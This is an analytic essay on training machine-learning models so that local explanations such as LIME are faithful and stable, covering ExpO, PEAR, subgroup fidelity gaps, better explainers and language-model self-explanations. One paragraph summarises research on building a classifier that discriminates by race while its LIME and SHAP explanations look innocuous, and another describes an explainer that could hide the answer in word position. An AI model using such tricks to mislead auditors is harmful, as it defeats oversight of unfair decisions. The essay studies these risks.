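The last row shows that the effect of $\gamma$ depends strongly on the neighbourhood. Because $\sigma$ enters as a fourth power, the weight that halves the curvature at $\sigma = 0.5$ does almost nothing at $\sigma = 0.1$, where halving it would take $\gamma = 10{,}000$. A value of $\gamma$ from one study is therefore useful in another only if the neighbourhoods match.

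In this example the labels contain no noise and the truth is strongly curved, so any flattening makes the predictions worse. Flattening can improve them when the labels are noisy and the truth is nearly flat. Suppose the truth is $0.1x^2$ and the model is fitted to 50 records whose labels have noise of variance 1. The ordinary least squares estimate of the coefficient is then typically off by about 0.1, as much as the coefficient itself, which adds about 0.02 to the expected error on new data. A penalty with $\gamma\sigma^4 = 1$ halves the estimate. This adds 0.005 of error from bias but reduces the error from noise to 0.005, so the total falls from about 0.02 to 0.01.

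With 5,000 records, the ordinary estimate would add only 0.0002 to the error, and the same penalty would raise this to about 0.005. So a penalty is most likely to improve accuracy when data are scarce and noisy or when the true relationship is close to linear, as on ExpO's day dataset. The bearing recordings, on which the network lost much of its advantage when its explanations improved, had over 200,000 sequences.

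### When fidelity and stability pull apart

Flattening the parabola improves both fidelity and stability, but the two conflict when someone makes the explanation steadier without changing the model. At $x = 3$, the line fitted to $x^2$ has a slope of 6. An explainer that halved every slope it reported would cut the instability at $\sigma = 0.5$ from 1 to 0.25, but its fidelity error at $x = 3$ would rise from 0.125 to 2.375. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that this approach, taken to the extreme, produces a constant explanation.

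An explanation can be made steadier without becoming less accurate. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that averaging explanations over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does, produces an explanation that is no more sensitive than the originals are on average and, under certain assumptions, is more faithful. For example, the average slope of the rippled function $x + 0.1\sin(20x)$ varies less from point to point than the slope of its tangent, and predicts the function better over a wide neighbourhood. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) argues that the right balance between such properties depends on the task.

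Changing the model can also improve one measure while worsening the other. On the day dataset, the one-dimensional penalty that Plumb and colleagues tested lowered the neighbourhood error of MAPLE's explanations by 22% but made them far less stable.

Results labelled "stability" are also not always comparable, because papers use the word differently. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses it for agreement between repeated explanations of the same input, and calls agreement between explanations of neighbouring records "regularity". An explainer that uses no random sampling would have perfect stability in this sense, even if its explanations changed greatly between neighbouring records.

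### Good scores from flat models

A model that gives the same output for every input has perfect fidelity and perfect stability. The prediction loss normally rules this out, but milder flattening is harder to notice. In the worked example, halving $a$ divided the fidelity error by four. Yet near $x = 1$, the best line explains 89% of the local variation in the model's output both before and after, because the model's slope halved along with its curvature. The line's forecasts are more accurate in absolute terms, which matters to an applicant who needs a particular score, but the model's shape is no closer to a line. A mean squared error reported without $R^2$ does not show this.

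A readable model can also score badly on fidelity. Plumb and colleagues found that LIME has difficulty explaining small decision trees, even though a person can read them directly. The tree's output jumps at every split, and a linear explanation can't reproduce those jumps.

### Averages and subgroups

Explanations can be good on average and still be poor for some people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how often LIME's surrogates agreed with a classifier's yes-or-no predictions, separately for groups defined by sex or race. The table gives the differences in percentage points, averaged over five runs. Overall agreement was above 85% for every model.

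| Prediction task and groups | Worst group below average, neural network | Worst group below average, logistic regression | Mean gap between groups, neural network | Mean gap between groups, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 20.6 | 2.4 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race | 21.4 | 2.0 | 12.2 | 1.5 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
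| Reoffending, by race | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

The group with the worst explanations can be the majority. For the income network, the worse-served group's explanations were 20.6 points worse than the other group's and 6.9 points worse than the average, which implies that the worse-served group made up about two thirds of the records.

The gaps were much smaller for logistic regression on three of the four tasks, and Balagopalan and colleagues suggest this may be because a linear surrogate matches a linear classifier better. If so, a fidelity penalty could narrow the gaps by making a network closer to linear. But it might not narrow them, because it only lowers the average error. Cutting the error by 0.01 for nine tenths of applicants reduces the penalty as much as cutting it by 0.09 for the remaining tenth. Balagopalan and colleagues did not test models trained with such a penalty.

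Uneven errors can also make a model look fairer than it is. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the fairness gap in the explanations differs from the gap in the model by the difference between the groups' average errors, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of one group and 40% of another. If the surrogates' approval rate is five points too low for the first group and five points too high for the second, the gap in the explanations is 10 points instead of 20.

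They tried to reduce the gaps by refitting LIME's surrogates with extra weight on the examples the surrogates got wrong. This helped with the neural network on three of the datasets but not on the reoffending data, and gaps of one to two points remained in some cases. In another experiment, they removed every feature that carried information about race from the law student data. This closed the gaps, but only because all the resulting models predicted the same outcome for everyone, so there were no differences in prediction to explain.

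The uniform criterion from the witness method would prevent a small group from keeping a large error, but it lowered accuracy considerably on the toxicity data. A limit on each group's average error would be less restrictive. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that groups need equal attribution quality to be equally able to understand explanations and act on them, but that equal quality is not enough.

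### Misleading explanations by design or by choice

Some misleading explanations are deliberate. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed how to build a classifier that decides purely by race but whose LIME and SHAP explanations look innocuous. A training penalty can't protect against an owner who wants to hide something, because the owner controls the training. An auditor who suspects discrimination should compare the model's actual decisions for different groups.

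Honest developers can also choose between explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared feature attributions across 24 datasets and found that models from different families can make the same predictions for different reasons. It argues that more data or better tuning would not remove the disagreement. Among equally accurate models, training for explanation quality favours the one that is easiest to describe. Its explanation can correctly describe how that model decides, but it is weaker evidence about what causes people to repay their loans.

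### The case for training models to be explained

Most of these objections apply at least as strongly to ordinary models, whose developers have done nothing to make explanations accurate. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) argue that both traditional approaches have disappointed, because researchers keep proposing explainers for finished models and then finding the explanations unfaithful, while models built to be interpretable often contain parts that are not, such as attention layers that operate on the output of an opaque network. They therefore recommend exploring other approaches. One of these, which ExpO fits, is to optimise a flexible model so that an explanation method becomes faithful to it.

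They identify two beliefs behind the approach. The first is that the approximate measure of faithfulness used in training is good enough. The subgroup results give reason to doubt this when the measure is an average over random neighbours. The second is that models can become faithfully explainable without losing performance. The worked example shows that this is false when the true relationship is curved and data are plentiful.

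Madsen and colleagues also warn about training an explainer and a predictor together. If the explainer chooses which words of a review to pass on, it could learn to pass on the first word for a positive review and the last word for a negative one. The predictor could then get the answer from the word's position, even though the explanation would appear to show which word was evidence for the prediction. ExpO avoids this because its explainer is a least-squares formula with nothing to learn.

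Even an accurate local explanation could inflate people's trust in a model. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that ExpO does not address this risk, and they did not ask about trust in their user study.

### Training explainers to agree

Someone who runs two explainers on the same prediction may get two different answers. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the practitioners interviewed said that they encountered this in their daily work. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, responded with a penalty on disagreement, which they call PEAR. For two explainers with attributions $E_1$ and $E_2$, the training loss is in effect

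$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L} - \lambda\big(\mu\, s(E_1, E_2) + (1-\mu)\, p(E_1, E_2)\big)$$

where $p$ is the correlation between the scores and $s$ is the correlation between their ranks. (The published formula has a plus sign, which would reward disagreement and is presumably a slip.) The explainers have to be differentiable, so Schwarzschild and colleagues used the input gradient and integrated gradients, and replaced the ranks with a smooth approximation.

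One argument is that a model should be closer to linear if its gradient at an input matches the average gradient along the path from a baseline to that input. This works only if integrated gradients leave out the usual multiplication by the feature values. For the linear model $3x_1 + x_2$ at the point (0.1, 1), the gradient is (3, 1), but integrated gradients with the multiplication and a baseline of zero give (0.3, 1), so the two rank the features in opposite orders.

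The experiments used three tabular datasets with six or seven features. On California Housing, the share of feature pairs that the two explainers put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad, a pair the penalty did not include, rose from 56% to 79%. On the Electricity dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and all the penalised networks remained more accurate than a linear model.

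Explainers could also agree because they have all become uninformative. To test for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data and checked how often explainers ranked at least one of them in the top five. The penalty reduced this rate from 11.8% to 9.1% for LIME on the Electricity data, and from 43.1% to under 1% for SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing. The agreement therefore did not come from random scores, though two explainers can still agree on a wrong answer.

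Weight decay also reduced the error of a linear fit to the network, by about as much as PEAR did, but it hardly improved agreement. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that linearity alone is not enough. But they measured linearity by the fit's mean absolute error on the network's raw scores, which also falls if the scores shrink, and weight decay tends to shrink them. Shrinking the scores would not improve agreement, because correlations ignore scale. The networks with weight decay may therefore have been flatter without being much more linear.

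PEAR is insensitive to scale, which gives it an advantage over ExpO-Stability, but its benefit to users is less certain. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test it with people, and they acknowledge that agreement between explanations does not in itself make a model more interpretable. They also note that XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, already shows strong agreement on many tabular datasets without any penalty for disagreement.

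### Improving the explainer instead

Using a better explainer does not reduce the model's accuracy, and it works on models that nobody can retrain. It can also remove errors the explainer itself introduces, such as those from fitting a line over too wide a neighbourhood.

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) introduces HF-LIME, which draws neighbours directly from a ball around the input and replaces LIME's linear surrogate with one that can bend at several points. In tests on five tabular datasets with three kinds of model and six neighbourhood widths, its root mean squared error was on average 65% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an older method that uses the same sampling but keeps the linear surrogate, had an error 47% lower than LIME's, so most of the improvement came from the sampling.

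A 65% reduction in root mean squared error corresponds to a reduction of roughly 88% in mean squared error, which is more than ExpO achieved for LIME on most of its datasets. The comparison is indirect because the models and neighbourhoods differ, but it suggests that much of the error ExpO removes could be removed without retraining.

The bending surrogate loses some simplicity because it uses terms such as $\max(0, x - t)$, and HF-LIME adds the coefficients of all the terms for a feature into one attribution. Suppose the model is V-shaped, with a slope of −2 to the left of $t$ and +2 to the right. The surrogate can match it exactly with $2\max(0, x - t) + 2\max(0, t - x)$, but the coefficients add up to 4, which is not the slope anywhere. The full surrogate's low error therefore may not carry over to the short list of attributions that a loan applicant would see. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos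 use a neural decision tree as the surrogate, which keeps the rules readable and improves fidelity over LIME's usual surrogates, but takes more computation.

For images, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the network fixed and change how integrated gradients share out the output. At each point on the path, their method, ERIG, divides the change in output among the pixels using weights

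$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$. A larger $\tau$ makes the weights more even and less sensitive to erratic gradients. Across eleven networks, attributions were on average about 47 times as stable as with the next-best method. Scores for ranking the important pixels hardly changed, with an average lead of 0.44%.

ERIG also shows the limits of improving only the explainer. If $\tau$ is extremely large, every pixel receives the same share, and the map is stable but uninformative. Myana and colleagues divide the change in an attribution into two parts. The first comes from the weights, and its upper bound falls as $\tau$ rises. The second comes from changes in the model's output along the path. Its upper bound depends on how steep and curved the model is, not on $\tau$, so only changing the model can lower it. Improving the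 explainer and training the model are therefore compatible, and a fair test of ExpO would measure how much it adds when the explainer is already good.

### Large language models

No published study appears to have trained a large language model with a neighbourhood penalty like ExpO's. One obstacle is computation. *Focus-LIME* (2026) points out that even a single LIME explanation needs more altered texts as the number of features grows, while users can make only a limited number of queries. It uses a small model to find the relevant parts of a long text, then queries the large model about those parts. In training, ExpO's full penalty would need more than 10,000 altered copies of a text with 10,000 words as features, or about 100 million words for one example at one step. The one-dimensional version needs few copies, but it has no effect on features that are only present or absent.

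The nearest equivalents prepare a model for the changes that an explainer will make. Madsen and colleagues describe work with RoBERTa and GPT-2, two older language models, in which training includes texts with words missing, so that deleting a word to test its importance no longer produces an unfamiliar kind of input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states a formal condition, that an attribution is faithful only if the model was trained on, or explicitly regularised for, the altered inputs that define it. Training on altered inputs makes the test more meaningful, but it doesn't push the model towards linearity.

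Other work trains the explanations that a language model writes for its own answers. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) addresses inconsistencies such as a model saying sparrows can fly because all birds can, then answering that penguins can't. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples with consistent explanations improved consistency by 10.0% in relative terms on the four datasets used for training and by 4.5% on seven others. This resembles stability training, although it works through the data instead of a penalty, and a model could still give the same false reason every time.

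Fidelity is harder to train for in written explanations because nobody knows the true reasons for a model's predictions. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore constructs training explanations that are more likely to be faithful but not guaranteed to be, such as ones that name a word that influenced the model's prediction.

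For language models, the explainer can also be improved without retraining the model. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tested its method on two models with 8 billion parameters by deleting the prompt's sentences in order of attributed importance and measuring how quickly the original answer became less likely. The method beat the standard way of combining attributions in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.
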